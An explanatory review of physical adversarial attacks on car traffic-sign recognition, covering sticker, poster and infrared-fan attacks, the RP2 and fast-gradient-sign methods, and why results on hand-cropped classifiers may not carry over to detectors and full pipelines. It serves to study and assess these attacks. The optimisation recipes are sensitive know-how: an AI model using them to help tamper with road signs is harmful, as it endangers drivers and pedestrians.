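# Why stop-sign attacks that fool an image classifier can fail on a complete sign-recognition system

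## How a car reads a stop sign and how the reading can be attacked

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the function in a car that finds and reads road signs from camera images. Some cars only show a small picture of the sign on the dashboard, while others also slow down in response. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and found that at least 13 offered camera-based sign recognition. The signs are read by neural networks, which are models that learn from labelled example pictures. A physical adversarial attack is a change to a real object, such as stickers or a poster, computed to make a vision model err. It can make the model misread a stop sign that a human driver still plainly recognizes. In the best-known case, described in *Robust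 Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign and got a network to read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

That network was a classifier, a model that receives one image and returns one label, without saying where the object is. A classifier alone is of little use in a car, because the camera captures whole street scenes, in which a sign may fill a few hundred pixels out of half a million. The car also needs a detector, which receives a whole scene and returns boxes around objects, each box with a label and a confidence score. Other software surrounds these models, and the whole chain of stages from camera image to decision is called the pipeline. Researchers have disagreed since the first sticker attacks about whether an attack that succeeds against one stage also succeeds against the whole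 pipeline.

### From camera frame to brakes

Software usually begins by shrinking the frame. In the demonstration videos for *Traffic Sign Classification Sample*, a small program that the chip company NVIDIA supplies with its driving software, frames of 2.3 megapixels shrink to 960 by 604 pixels, about a quarter of the original number. A distant stop sign 40 pixels wide becomes about 20 pixels wide, and any sticker on it loses detail in the same proportion before a neural network processes the image.

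A detector then searches the frame and draws a bounding box, the rectangle around an object it has found. If a separate classifier reads the sign, the software cuts out the contents of the box (the crop) and rescales them a second time, because such a classifier typically accepts only one input size. The software therefore enlarges the crop of a distant sign and shrinks that of a near one. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a survey by Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), reports that images in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, the dataset used in most of this research, range from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels. The classifiers in the 2017 sticker experiment took inputs of 32 by 32 pixels, according to a critique by Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*.

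The classifier gives this square a score for each kind of sign it can recognize, and the highest score determines the label. The American version of SignNet, NVIDIA's classifier, for example, has 312 outputs and 273 distinct labels. The software may also discard any crop with a low confidence score. The research pipeline in *Rogue Signs* (2018), a study of doctored advertisements and logos, does this on the assumption that the detector boxed something that wasn't a sign.

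The system repeats these steps many times a second, and its results differ from frame to frame. NVIDIA's sample program doesn't track signs between frames, and NVIDIA warns users that detections may flicker. A commercial system can hardly brake on a detection that comes and goes. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi argued for tracking in *Traffic Sign Detection for U.S. Roads* (2014). Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a car would classify about every tenth frame and take a majority vote, but they had no car to test this on. When Wang and colleagues tested four recent production car models, three kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed the sign's position.

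The system's output depends on the sign and the car. Wang and colleagues found that a new speed limit appeared on the display only when the car was halfway past the sign, which makes sense because the limit starts there. A stop sign has to appear earlier. In a car that acts on signs, the last stage is braking. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the Model S owner's manual, describes a feature that combines the forward cameras with GPS data and slows the car to a stop while cruise control or automatic steering is on. According to the Model Y edition of the page, even the newest map data lacks some stop signs, so the feature relies heavily on the cameras.

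Driverless cars may run further checks after recognising a stop sign and before braking. *Stop sign detection and response* (Silver, Ferguson and colleagues, 2016), a Google patent from before the company's car project became Waymo, describes these steps. The computer compares the position of a recognised stop sign with a stored map. If the map has no stop sign there, the computer works out whether the sign applies to the car from its position relative to the lane, its height, its size and how close it is to a pedestrian or a school bus. The computer then chooses a response. For instance, it follows the ordinary rules of the junction for a fixed sign, but if somebody is holding up a sign in the lane, it waits until the sign is gone.

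Pavlitska and colleagues argue that attacks on sign recognition are especially dangerous because a car can read signs only by camera, so no other sensor can correct an error. This is largely right for the lettering on the sign, but a map or the junction itself can also indicate that the car must stop. NVIDIA's *Pursuing Perfection for Intersection Detection* presents a network called WaitNet that infers from the whole scene that the car is approaching a place where it must wait, without piecing the junction together from separate signs, lights and lane markings.

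### One model or two

There are two common ways to find and name a sign. In one, a single detector does both, processing the frame once and returning a box already labelled "stop". Most academic attacks on detectors use general-purpose models of this kind, mainly from the YOLO and Faster R-CNN families. (Engineers call Faster R-CNN a "two-stage detector" because it proposes boxes before it labels them, but it is still one model that takes in a scene and outputs labelled boxes.) The versions that researchers can download are usually trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which the stop sign is the only labelled road sign. An attack can make such a detector label a stop sign as a vase, but not as a speed-limit sign, because the model has no such label.

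In the other arrangement, a detector finds signs without identifying their type, and a separate classifier names them. NVIDIA's automated-driving software, DRIVE AV, uses WaitNet as the detector and SignNet as the classifier. In *Classifying Traffic Signs and Traffic Lights with SignNet and LightNet DNNs*, Rodriguez Hervas explains that separating the tasks lets engineers tune the detector for precision (the share of its boxes that hold a sign) and recall (the share of real signs that get a box) without disturbing the classifier. WaitNet can also use context from the rest of the scene to find signs. SignNet covers some 300 American and 200 European sign types. A single flat list of classes would be hard to extend that far, so the network identifies key features of a sign independently, and a later step combines them into a sign type. *Rogue Signs* uses an older, simpler version, in which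 a geometric routine finds circular shapes and a neural network classifies them.

The best public evidence for robotaxis is again a patent. Waymo's *Pipeline architecture for road sign detection and evaluation* (Kabkab, 2024) describes a general sign detector that combines camera images with data from lidar, a laser scanner that measures depth, height and reflection strength. One or more classifiers and a reader for text and symbols then process each detected sign, and a further step resolves conflicts between their outputs. A patent shows what a company wanted to protect, and Waymo's cars may use a different system. The lidar still matters for an attacker because a printed pattern that confuses the camera image does not obviously remove a flat metal plate on a pole from a laser scan.

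Much less is public about ordinary driver assistance, which most sign-reading cars use. Tesla's manual describes what the feature does but not the models inside it. NVIDIA is a supplier, and its documentation does not cover what any particular carmaker has built on its products. Wang and colleagues treat commercial systems as closed by default. They prepared attacks on both a YOLO model and a Faster R-CNN model for their tests because they could not know which would be the closer match. Anyone who wants to know how a sticker will affect a given car therefore has to guess at the system's design or drive the car past the sign.

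The 2017 classifier corresponds to the second model in the two-model arrangement. Eykholt and colleagues built it on what they called a standard "crop-resize-then-classify" pipeline and cropped the images by hand.

### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The alteration is computed, and the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, fits on one line:

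x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(f(x), y))

Here x is the image, as a list of pixel values, f is the model and y is the correct label. J is the loss, a number that is small when the model's output agrees with the label and large when it does not. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, whereas the attacker adjusts the image to raise it. The gradient, ∇ₓ J, measures how the loss changes as each pixel value increases; "sign" keeps only the direction of that change, plus or minus, and ε sets the size of the step. With ε at 4 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, no value moves by more than four levels, which a person would hardly notice. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and all the steps push the loss the same way, so their small effects can add up to a large change. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker uses the loss for that label and reverses the step to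 lower it.

The recipe assumes that the attacker can edit the numbers that enter the model. On a road, the attacker can edit only the sign, and Eykholt and colleagues list the difficulties this creates. Printers cannot reproduce every colour. Imperfections in the camera sensor may hide a change of four brightness levels, so the pattern has to be strong enough for a camera to pick up. The attacker cannot alter the background, as a purely digital attack can. The light changes, and the angle of view shifts as the car approaches. Between 40 feet and 5 feet from the sign, the sign's width in the camera image grows eightfold.

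A pattern computed for one photograph tends to fail when the viewpoint, size or lighting changes. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, in which a computer tries the pattern on hundreds of turned, shrunk or darkened variants of the scene and keeps the changes that raise the classifier's loss on average. The resulting pattern is coarser and far more visible than one made for a digital image; the stickers used in 2017 were easy to see but looked like graffiti. The pattern is also optimised only for the variations that the attacker sampled. If the attacker varied the distance and angle but always cropped the sign neatly, the pattern may fail when the detector's box sits a little to one side.

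### Goals and access

Attacks on sign recognition can aim to cause different errors. In a misclassification attack, the system finds the sign but reads it as another sign. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses which other sign, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real sign, so a car may miss a stop sign and drive into a junction. An appearing attack makes the system report a sign that is not there, so a car may brake hard in front of the traffic behind it. *Rogue Signs* demonstrated an appearing attack with harmless-looking logos that the software read as traffic signs.

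A hiding attack can't work on a classifier alone, because the classifier returns a label for every image it receives. In a pipeline, though, confusing the classifier can also hide the sign. *Rogue Signs* discards low-confidence crops, so a sticker that only lowers the classifier's confidence, without pushing it toward a particular wrong label, could make the sign disappear from the output.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. A white-box attack is computed with full access to the target, including the internal weights needed to calculate the gradient in the formula. A transfer attack is computed on one model, the surrogate, and used on a target whose internals the attacker does not know, in the hope that both models make the same mistakes. The surrogate can be a public model or one the attacker has trained on the target's outputs.

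Eykholt and colleagues worked with white-box access. They argued that defenders should plan for the strongest attacker, and that a real attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's model. The first argument still holds, but the second looks weaker now because Wang and colleagues know of no effective general way to reverse-engineer commercial sign recognition. A car that shows one icon per sign, in some cases only as it drives past, presumably gives an attacker very little information for copying its model. The realistic attack on a car on the road is therefore one that transfers from another model, and a white-box success rate is closer to an upper limit.

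Most of the published evidence concerns classifiers. Of the 19 attacks that Pavlitska and colleagues tabulated in 2023, 11 targeted a classifier alone. In these experiments, the network receives the attack pattern in an image that contains little besides the sign. In a car, the pattern must first get through the shrinking of the frame, the detector, the crop and the second rescaling. The system then checks the resulting label against earlier frames, and perhaps a map, before the label can affect braking. Any of these stages might spoil the attack. Some might help it, because a detector can miss a sign that a classifier would have had to label. Experiments are needed to determine which stages stop attacks that work on a classifier from working on a car, and how much each stage reduces the success rate.

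## The sticker attack on a classifier that is handed the sign

Eykholt and colleagues named the method behind their stickers Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It is a targeted attack, in which a computer searches for a change to the sign that produces the chosen label. If the change had to work in only one photograph, the search would need two terms, one to keep the change small and one to pull the classifier's output toward the wrong label. For a real sign, the search also has to allow for printing and changing viewpoints:

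minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

### Computing the stickers

Here δ is the change to the sign's pixel values, f is the classifier and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. J is the loss for that label, so the attacker wants it to be low.

M is the mask, a grid the size of the classifier's input. Its value is one where the attacker may change the sign and zero elsewhere, so multiplying δ by M removes changes outside the permitted area. This keeps the pattern off the background and lets the attacker choose its outline, such as the graffiti-like shapes of the 2017 stickers. If the input is 32 by 32 pixels and a 76-centimetre stop sign fills the image, each cell of the mask covers a square about 2.4 centimetres wide, so the pattern cannot hold much fine detail.

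The size penalty, λ‖M·δ‖ₚ, combines all the changes into one number and weights it by λ. A higher λ gives a fainter pattern and usually a weaker attack. The value of p determines how the changes are combined. With p = 1, the penalty uses the sum of the absolute changes, and the search tends to leave most pixels alone and change a few strongly. With p = 2, it uses the square root of the sum of squares, which penalizes large single changes heavily and spreads the pattern more evenly. Eykholt and colleagues first ran the search with p = 1 and a mask covering the whole sign, which concentrated the changes in the areas where the classifier was easiest to mislead. They then placed sticker-shaped masks over those areas and ran the search again with p = 2.

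NPS is the non-printability score, which the team borrowed from earlier work on printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition. For each colour in the pattern, the computer measures the distance to every colour the printer can produce and multiplies these distances together. The score is the sum of these products. If the printer can reproduce a colour exactly, one of that colour's distances is zero, so its product is zero and it adds nothing to the penalty. A colour far from every printable colour adds a lot, which pushes the search toward colours that will look the same on paper.

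The last term, the expected loss, applies expectation over transformation by averaging J over many views xᵢ of the sign. Some are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. Others are synthetic variants, which the team made by cropping the sign at random, changing the brightness or distorting the image. They included real photographs because they suspected that synthetic variation alone would miss some physical effects. The function Tᵢ transforms the pattern in the same way as the sign in each view, so that the pattern turns when the sign turns. The attacker then prints the resulting pattern, cuts it out and sticks it on the sign.

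### Two classifiers, fifteen positions and a drive

Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers to attack. They trained one, LISA-CNN, on LISA, a dataset of American road signs. LISA covers 47 types of sign, but many are rare, so the team kept only the 17 with the most examples. The network is small, with three convolutional layers, which detect local visual patterns, and a final layer that combines their outputs. It labelled 91% of its test images correctly.

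GTSRB-CNN was trained on the German benchmark and reached 95.7% accuracy. The team had no German stop sign to put stickers on, so they replaced the German stop signs in the dataset with American ones from LISA. The classifier correctly identified 99.4% of the team's own 181 stop-sign photographs. The stickers therefore had to fool a classifier that almost always recognised clean stop signs, at least in photographs like these.

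The lab test used 15 camera positions. Five were 5 feet from the sign, at angles from 0 to 60 degrees. Three were at 10 feet, two each at 15 and 20 feet, and one each at 25, 30 and 40 feet, where the camera faced the sign head-on. Eight of the 15 positions were therefore within 10 feet, where a driver would already be passing the sign, so these close views count for more in the lab percentages than they do in a normal approach.

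For the drive-by test, the team mounted a smartphone on a car and drove along a straight road toward the sign at between 0 and 20 mph. They recorded from about 250 feet away until they passed the sign. They sampled every tenth frame; sampling every fifteenth made no significant difference. At a steady 20 mph, the approach takes about eight and a half seconds, so a phone that records 30 frames a second would yield about 25 sampled frames. Each drive-by percentage was therefore probably calculated from a few dozen frames.

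The success rate for the lab test is

Σ 1{f(A(c)) = y* and f(c) = y} / Σ 1{f(c) = y}

where c is a picture of the clean sign from one position, A(c) is a picture of the altered sign from the same position and y is the correct label. The expression 1{…} equals one if the statement in the braces is true and zero if it is not. A view therefore counts only if the classifier reads the clean sign correctly from there, which prevents the attacker from taking credit for the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The formula is also strict about the outcome. If the attacker wants "Speed Limit 45" and the classifier answers "Yield", the attack has failed, although a car would still have lost the stop sign. There is no term for a view in which the system never finds the sign, because every image in the test already has the sign in it, cropped and ready.

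### Lab and drive-by results

The team tried three kinds of altered stop sign. The first was a full-size printed poster of a stop sign with a subtle pattern over its whole surface. The other two were real signs with stickers, one with the graffiti words LOVE and HATE and the other with black and white blocks that resembled abstract art.

Against LISA-CNN, the poster worked from all 15 lab positions and in every sampled drive-by frame. In the lab, the classifier's average confidence in "Speed Limit 45" was about 81%. The art stickers also worked from all 15 positions and in 84.8% of drive-by frames, while the graffiti stickers worked from 10 positions (66.67%). Against GTSRB-CNN, with the German 80 km/h limit as the target, a new set of art stickers worked from 12 positions (80%) and in 87.5% of drive-by frames. Because there were only 15 positions, one changed reading would move a lab result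 by almost seven percentage points.

The confidence scores better indicate how decisive these results were. Each cell in the table below shows the winning label and its confidence, followed by the runner-up's confidence.

| Position | LISA-CNN, art stickers | LISA-CNN, graffiti stickers | GTSRB-CNN, art stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ft, 0° | Limit 45: 0.64 / 0.11 | Stop: 0.40 / 0.27 | Limit 80: 0.88 / 0.07 |
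| 5 ft, 15° | Limit 45: 0.39 / 0.30 | Stop: 0.40 / 0.26 | Limit 80: 0.94 / 0.03 |
| 5 ft, 30° | Limit 45: 0.43 / 0.29 | Limit 45: 0.25 / 0.18 | Limit 80: 0.86 / 0.03 |
| 5 ft, 45° | Limit 45: 0.37 / 0.31 | Yield: 0.21 / 0.20 | Keep Right: 0.82 / 0.12 |
| 5 ft, 60° | Limit 45: 0.53 / 0.16 | Stop: 0.39 / 0.19 | Limit 80: 0.55 / 0.31 |
| 10 ft, 0° | Limit 45: 0.77 / 0.04 | Limit 45: 0.48 / 0.23 | Limit 80: 0.98 / <0.01 |
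| 10 ft, 15° | Limit 45: 0.71 / 0.08 | Limit 45: 0.58 / 0.21 | Stop: 0.75 / 0.20 |
| 10 ft, 30° | Limit 45: 0.47 / 0.30 | Stop: 0.34 / 0.26 | Limit 80: 0.77 / 0.11 |
| 15 ft, 0° | Limit 45: 0.79 / 0.05 | Limit 45: 0.54 / 0.22 | Limit 80: 0.98 / 0.01 |
| 15 ft, 15° | Limit 45: 0.79 / 0.06 | Limit 45: 0.67 / 0.15 | Stop: 0.90 / 0.06 |
| 20 ft, 0° | Limit 45: 0.68 / 0.12 | Limit 45: 0.62 / 0.18 | Limit 80: 0.95 / 0.03 |
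| 20 ft, 15° | Limit 45: 0.67 / 0.11 | Limit 45: 0.70 / 0.08 | Limit 80: 0.97 / 0.01 |
| 25 ft, 0° | Limit 45: 0.67 / 0.08 | Limit 45: 0.58 / 0.17 | Limit 80: 0.99 / <0.01 |
| 30 ft, 0° | Limit 45: 0.76 / 0.10 | Limit 45: 0.60 / 0.19 | Limit 80: 0.99 / <0.01 |
| 40 ft, 0° | Limit 45: 0.68 / 0.14 | Limit 45: 0.54 / 0.21 | Limit 80: 0.99 / <0.01 |

The art stickers' 100% success rate on LISA-CNN includes some narrow margins. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier's confidence was 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for "Stop". In four of the 15 views, the top confidence was below 0.5 and "Stop" came second with about 0.3. A pipeline that discarded every reading below 0.5 would have missed the sign in those four views, but would not have reported a speed limit. All four views were within 10 feet and at an angle, as were most of the graffiti stickers' failures. From farther away, both sets of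 stickers fooled the classifier by a clear margin.

GTSRB-CNN's confidence was far higher, even when the attack failed. From 15 feet straight ahead, it classified the altered sign as an 80 km/h limit with a confidence of 0.98. With the camera 15 degrees to the side, it classified the same sign as "Stop" with 0.90. The output changed in the same way at 10 feet, but at 20 feet the angle made almost no difference. Fifteen positions are a sparse sample if the output can flip between neighbouring ones, so we can infer little from the lab results about the positions in between. In one of the attack's three failures the output was "Keep Right", so GTSRB-CNN misclassified the stop sign from 13 of the 15 positions, one more than the official score.

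The team also tested a Right Turn warning sign, for which they raised λ and altered only the arrow, to keep the change faint. LISA-CNN misclassified the sign from all 15 positions, but gave the target label, "Stop", from only 11 and "Yield" or "Added Lane" from the other four. In several views no label had high confidence, and at 5 feet and 30 degrees "Stop" was the top label at just 0.13. The method also worked on other objects. A single sticker on each caused Inception-v3, a general-purpose image classifier, to label a microwave as a phone in nine of ten views and a coffee mug as a cash machine in ten of 14.

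Eykholt and colleagues argued that an attack with high success rates in both the lab and the drive-by test would probably work in the physical conditions that cars commonly meet. Their results support this well for distance, angle and slow movement. The drive-by rates are close to the lab rates, although the car started more than six times as far from the sign as the farthest lab position. The argument applies less well to the software that would process those images in a car.

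### The crop

The team cropped every picture of the altered sign by hand to match the clean pictures used in the search. In the drive-by test, they also cropped the sign out of each frame they took from the video. At 250 feet, a stop sign spans little more than half a degree of the camera's view, or perhaps 20 pixels in ordinary phone video. A person who knows where the sign is can still find it and draw a neat square around it, but it is much less certain that a detector would.

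The published rates therefore measure how often the classifier misreads the altered sign when the sign has already been found and framed well. In a two-model system, the overall rate of misreading is this rate multiplied by the chance that the sign is found and framed well. A classifier experiment cannot measure that chance. The stickers might even change it, since a pattern that confuses a classifier could also make the sign harder or easier to detect.

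Eykholt and colleagues put detectors outside the paper's scope and acknowledged that Lu and colleagues had failed to fool detectors with altered signs. Eykholt's group later repeated the art-sticker test with pseudo-random crops, which lowered the targeted success rate, and extended RP2 to a detector. They left open whether the stickers would transfer to other classifiers.

### Sign classifiers in isolation since 2025

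Researchers have continued to test attacks on classifiers alone, often with the same two networks. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for a sticker that would work on any road sign, but tested it only on LISA-CNN, which they described as the most common model for the task. They overlaid the outlines of several signs to find the area they all share. They then tried plain black and white rectangles at every position in this area and kept the position where the network's average confidence in the wrong labels was highest.

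A single black rectangle made LISA-CNN read a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign as pedestrian crossings, with confidences between 65% and 88%. The rectangle measured 40% of the sign's size in one direction and 50% in the other, so its area was a fifth of the square around the sign. Etim and Szefer note that a bigger black sticker hides more of the sign, so it is hard to separate a weakness in the network from obstruction. The best single white rectangle failed on the yield sign.

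Etim and Szefer also pasted the rectangles digitally onto three Street View images, one per sign, instead of photographing real stickers. They do not explain how they cut the signs out of the street scenes, and no detector had to find a sign. Their stated assumptions also exclude any check against a map or a second sensor.

Two other teams did photograph their patterns, but only at short range. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined the pattern to a narrow ring around the edge of the sign, where drivers are less likely to notice it than on the lettering. They printed pictures of altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. They cropped the photographs before passing them to the classifiers, but do not say how. An A4 sheet is 21 centimetres wide, so even at 1.5 metres a printed sign looked as large as a full-size stop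 sign would from about 5.4 metres. Even within this range, the success rate fell with distance, which Ji and colleagues attribute partly to the small size of the prints.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) tests a defence called LAMDA, a training method that teaches a sign classifier to connect images with written descriptions of the signs, such as "red sign with white bar". The text model is needed only in training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before. For the physical test, the researchers used RP2 to compute two horizontal bars, printed them on paper and attached them to a real Speed Limit 35 sign, covering about 19% of its surface. They photographed the sign from four distances between 76 and 458 centimetres, but do not state how they cropped the photographs.

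Both experiments also tested whether patterns computed on one network fool others, which Eykholt and colleagues had not tested. Ji and colleagues computed their printed patterns on a version of GTSRB-CNN and fooled that network in 78.3% of the photographs. The same prints fooled three other networks in 43.3% to 51.7%. MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed all their attacks on fixed target models and tested them on four newer networks. With ordinary training, these networks misread the Speed Limit 35 sign in 10 of 16 cases (four networks at four distances). RP2 patterns can evidently transfer between classifiers, but they succeed considerably less often when the attacker cannot compute them on the target.

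With LAMDA, misread cases fell from 10 to 4. Sixteen readings of one sign are not much evidence, and the gains on the larger image collections were smaller. With ordinary training, the four networks correctly classified between 50% and 67% of the RP2 examples from the German benchmark. LAMDA added two to five percentage points there and two to eight on the LISA images. Neither team tested a detector, and Ji and colleagues list detection as future work.

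*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) does include detectors. It describes an attack on signs with infrared light, using a two-bladed fan that carries infrared lamps and spins in front of the sign. People cannot see the light, but a camera without an infrared filter records a bright magenta shape, either a full disc or two opposite sectors of one. To decide where to put the fan, the team pasted pictures of the disc at one position after another on a photograph of the sign and counted how often two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small, gave a wrong label.

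They then set up a 30-centimetre fan in front of a real stop sign and filmed it for 30 seconds at a time from 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. They measured the share of frames given any wrong label, which is an easier goal than the specific wrong label targeted in 2017. ResNet-50 misread at least 99.7% of frames at every distance, and ConvNeXt small misread between 41% and 100%. The usual wrong label was "No Vehicles", which in Germany is a white disc with a red border, so a glowing disc on a red sign may simply look like one. They also ran a moving test in an indoor car park, at no more than 10 km/h, with a smaller fan on a 30 km/h sign. Seven classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of frames, depending on the network and the run.

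The attack does not work in bright daylight, when the camera's exposure is too short to capture the whole shape. An infrared filter on the same camera also restored every reading. Kühr and colleagues describe cropping the source photograph to a square for their simulation, but for the filmed frames they write only that they extracted each image from the video and ran it through the classifier. They chose not to test a complete vehicle because, they argue, planning and control software differs too much between cars.

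They did, however, run the stop-sign footage through two detectors trained on COCO. YOLO11 was never fooled at 5 metres. At 10 metres it failed in 44% of frames with the full disc and 91% with the two sectors, and at 15 and 20 metres it failed in every frame with either pattern. Faster R-CNN failed only with the two sectors at 20 metres, where it was fooled in every frame. These figures do not distinguish signs the detector missed from signs it mislabelled.

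The Faster R-CNN result is not clean evidence that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. Kühr and colleagues had chosen the fan's position using two classifiers, so the detectors faced an attack designed for other models. ConvNeXt base, a larger relative of one of those classifiers, also resisted well when trained on German signs, misreading at most 22.5% of frames at any distance. Faster R-CNN's resistance may therefore have had little to do with the need to find the sign first.

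## What changes when the system must find the sign first

A detector receives the whole frame and has to find the parts that may contain a sign before it can label one. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that fooling a detector was therefore very different from fooling a classifier, and that there was no evidence anyone could fool a detector with a real stop sign. They had tested two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, which search the frame in different ways.

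### How the two detectors search a frame

Early detectors used a separate, slow routine to find likely object locations. In 2015, Shaoqing Ren and colleagues replaced that routine with a neural network in their detector, Faster R-CNN. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) calls this the detector's main contribution.

The detector first passes the frame through a convolutional network to produce a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that records which visual patterns, such as edges or patches of colour, occur in which part of the frame. A small second network, the region proposal network, slides over the map. At each position it starts from k template boxes of different sizes and proportions, called anchors. According to *Object Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), it outputs 4k numbers per position that place the boxes and 2k scores for whether each box holds an object.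 If k is 9 and the map has 60 by 40 positions, the network rates 21,600 boxes per frame. Most of them cover road, sky or trees, and only those with the best scores go on to the next step.

Each remaining box, or proposal, marks out a region of the feature map. In a step called pooling, the detector divides the region into a fixed number of cells and keeps the strongest value in each, so large and small boxes produce lists of the same length. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) describes how the final layers use this list to choose a label or "background" and adjust the box again. Several proposals usually cover the same sign, so the software then keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any others with the same label that overlap it heavily.

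The proposal network and the final layers share one feature map of the full photograph, rather than working from a cropped image of the sign. *Faster R-CNN* (2015) justifies sharing the map by the computing time it saves. Each value in the map depends on an area of the photograph that can extend beyond the sign, so the pole, the sky or a nearby hedge can affect the label.

YOLO has no separate proposal step. The version that Lu and colleagues describe resizes the frame to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of seven by seven cells, each 64 pixels wide. Later versions use finer grids. For each cell, the network predicts boxes, confidence scores and labels in one pass, using features from much of the image. The software then removes low-scoring and duplicate boxes. The resizing makes distant signs hard to find. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide, a stop sign 40 pixels wide shrinks to about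 nine pixels.

A classifier that works on hand-cropped pictures receives only the sign, at the same size and in the same place each time, and must label it as some kind of sign. In a detector, the surroundings also affect the label, the box around the sign may be off-centre, and there may be no output. A detector also produces many overlapping boxes, so changing the label of one gains an attacker little if a neighbouring box is still labelled "stop sign" with a high score.

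### The July 2017 tests

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, computed adversarial patterns directly against the YOLO detector. They took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car and made three altered versions of each of the first 100. One was made with the fast gradient sign method, another by repeating that method in 20 smaller steps, and the third with L-BFGS, an optimisation routine that looks for a small change with a large effect. The fast gradient sign version could change each pixel value by up to 51 of the 255 brightness levels, far more than was usual in earlier work.

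A detector such as YOLO outputs a long list of box coordinates, object confidences and label confidences, rather than one label that an attacker can aim to change. In a hiding attack, the team looked for patterns that pushed every number in the list toward zero, so that YOLO would report nothing. The team said this approach was not ideal, because much of the effort went into numbers unrelated to the stop sign.

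They printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. As a control, they computed patterns on a sign classifier for the last 30 photographs and tested those patterns on YOLO as well. The table shows how often YOLO found the printed sign.

| Printed sign | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, first 100 photographs | 65% | 28% |
| Altered for YOLO, fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
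| Altered for YOLO, 20 smaller steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered for YOLO, L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |
| Unaltered, last 30 photographs | 67% | 30% |
| Altered for the classifier, fast gradient sign | 47% | 7% |
| Altered for the classifier, 20 smaller steps | 40% | 20% |
| Altered for the classifier, L-BFGS | 67% | 34% |

At half a metre, the 20-step attack on YOLO more than halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found the attacked prints about as often as the unaltered ones, and Lu and colleagues concluded that distance destroys the pattern. This conclusion is less convincing because YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered prints at that distance. Those it still found were presumably the clearest, and so the hardest for an attack to hide.

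One of the patterns computed on the classifier, the fast gradient sign version, worked better from farther away. Detection fell from 47% at half a metre to 7% at 1.5 metres, though this group had only 30 signs, so 7% is two signs and the exact figure means little. Lu and colleagues think the classifier attack produced coarser patterns, which a camera can still pick up at a distance. If they are right, distance protects mainly against fine patterns and less against coarse ones, such as the stickers on the best-known altered stop signs.

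Lu and colleagues also attached poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove toward it several times, running YOLO on two frames a second. YOLO labelled one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in the rest. Otherwise, altering a print made little difference, although YOLO found all the prints later in the approach than a real stop sign. The researchers argued that a car taking a running majority vote over its frames would still register the sign.

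Unlike RP2, Eykholt and colleagues' method, none of the three methods used in the July tests averages over viewpoints. The tests therefore show that a pattern computed for one picture of a sign rarely keeps working as a car approaches, but they don't cover patterns designed to work throughout the approach.

### The stickers on two detectors

After Eykholt's group released its sticker signs, Lu and colleagues obtained the group's images and videos and, in October 2017, ran two off-the-shelf detectors on them, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detectors found every altered sign in the still pictures. In the videos, Lu and colleagues report, both found the poster and the stickered signs about as well as the real stop sign. Faster R-CNN was more accurate and could find smaller signs. YOLO improved when Eykholt's group supplied the videos in full resolution.

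The October paper contains no success rates. Lu and colleagues show sample frames, link to the processed videos and consider the result too clear to need a significance test. Without frame counts, a reader cannot tell whether the stickers made the detectors miss the sign in one frame in ten or in none, or how far away each sign was when a detector first found it. A large effect is unlikely, though, because it would have been obvious in the videos. Stickers that had made a classifier report a speed limit in about 85% of drive-by frames had no obvious effect on either detector.

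### Why a hand crop might favour the attacker

Lu and colleagues gave four reasons why hand-cropping was a poor substitute for detection. One is that it removes most of the effect of distance and angle. When a person crops the sign and software resizes the crop to 32 by 32 pixels, a sign at 40 feet looks much like one at 5 feet, apart from some lost detail. The attack may then seem to work at every distance only because the classifier's inputs barely differ.

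This also solved a puzzle for Lu and colleagues. A network learns to give the right label from many angles and distances, but nobody trains it to make the same mistake from all of them, so it would be odd if its errors were that consistent. Detectors also remove some of the variation, however, which weakens the argument. Faster R-CNN pools every proposal to the same size, and Lu and colleagues accept that a detector's box may well reduce the effects of scale and angle, at least for flat objects such as signs.

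They also argued that the classifier's low resolution leaves an attacker fewer pixels to change. Its input has 1,024 pixels, while a single YOLO cell covers 4,096 and the cell's prediction draws on an even wider area. Resolution matters less for stickers than for digital attacks, since a sticker that covers a fifth of the sign covers about a fifth of its pixels at any resolution. A larger input also adds no detail to a distant sign that spans 20 pixels in the camera frame.

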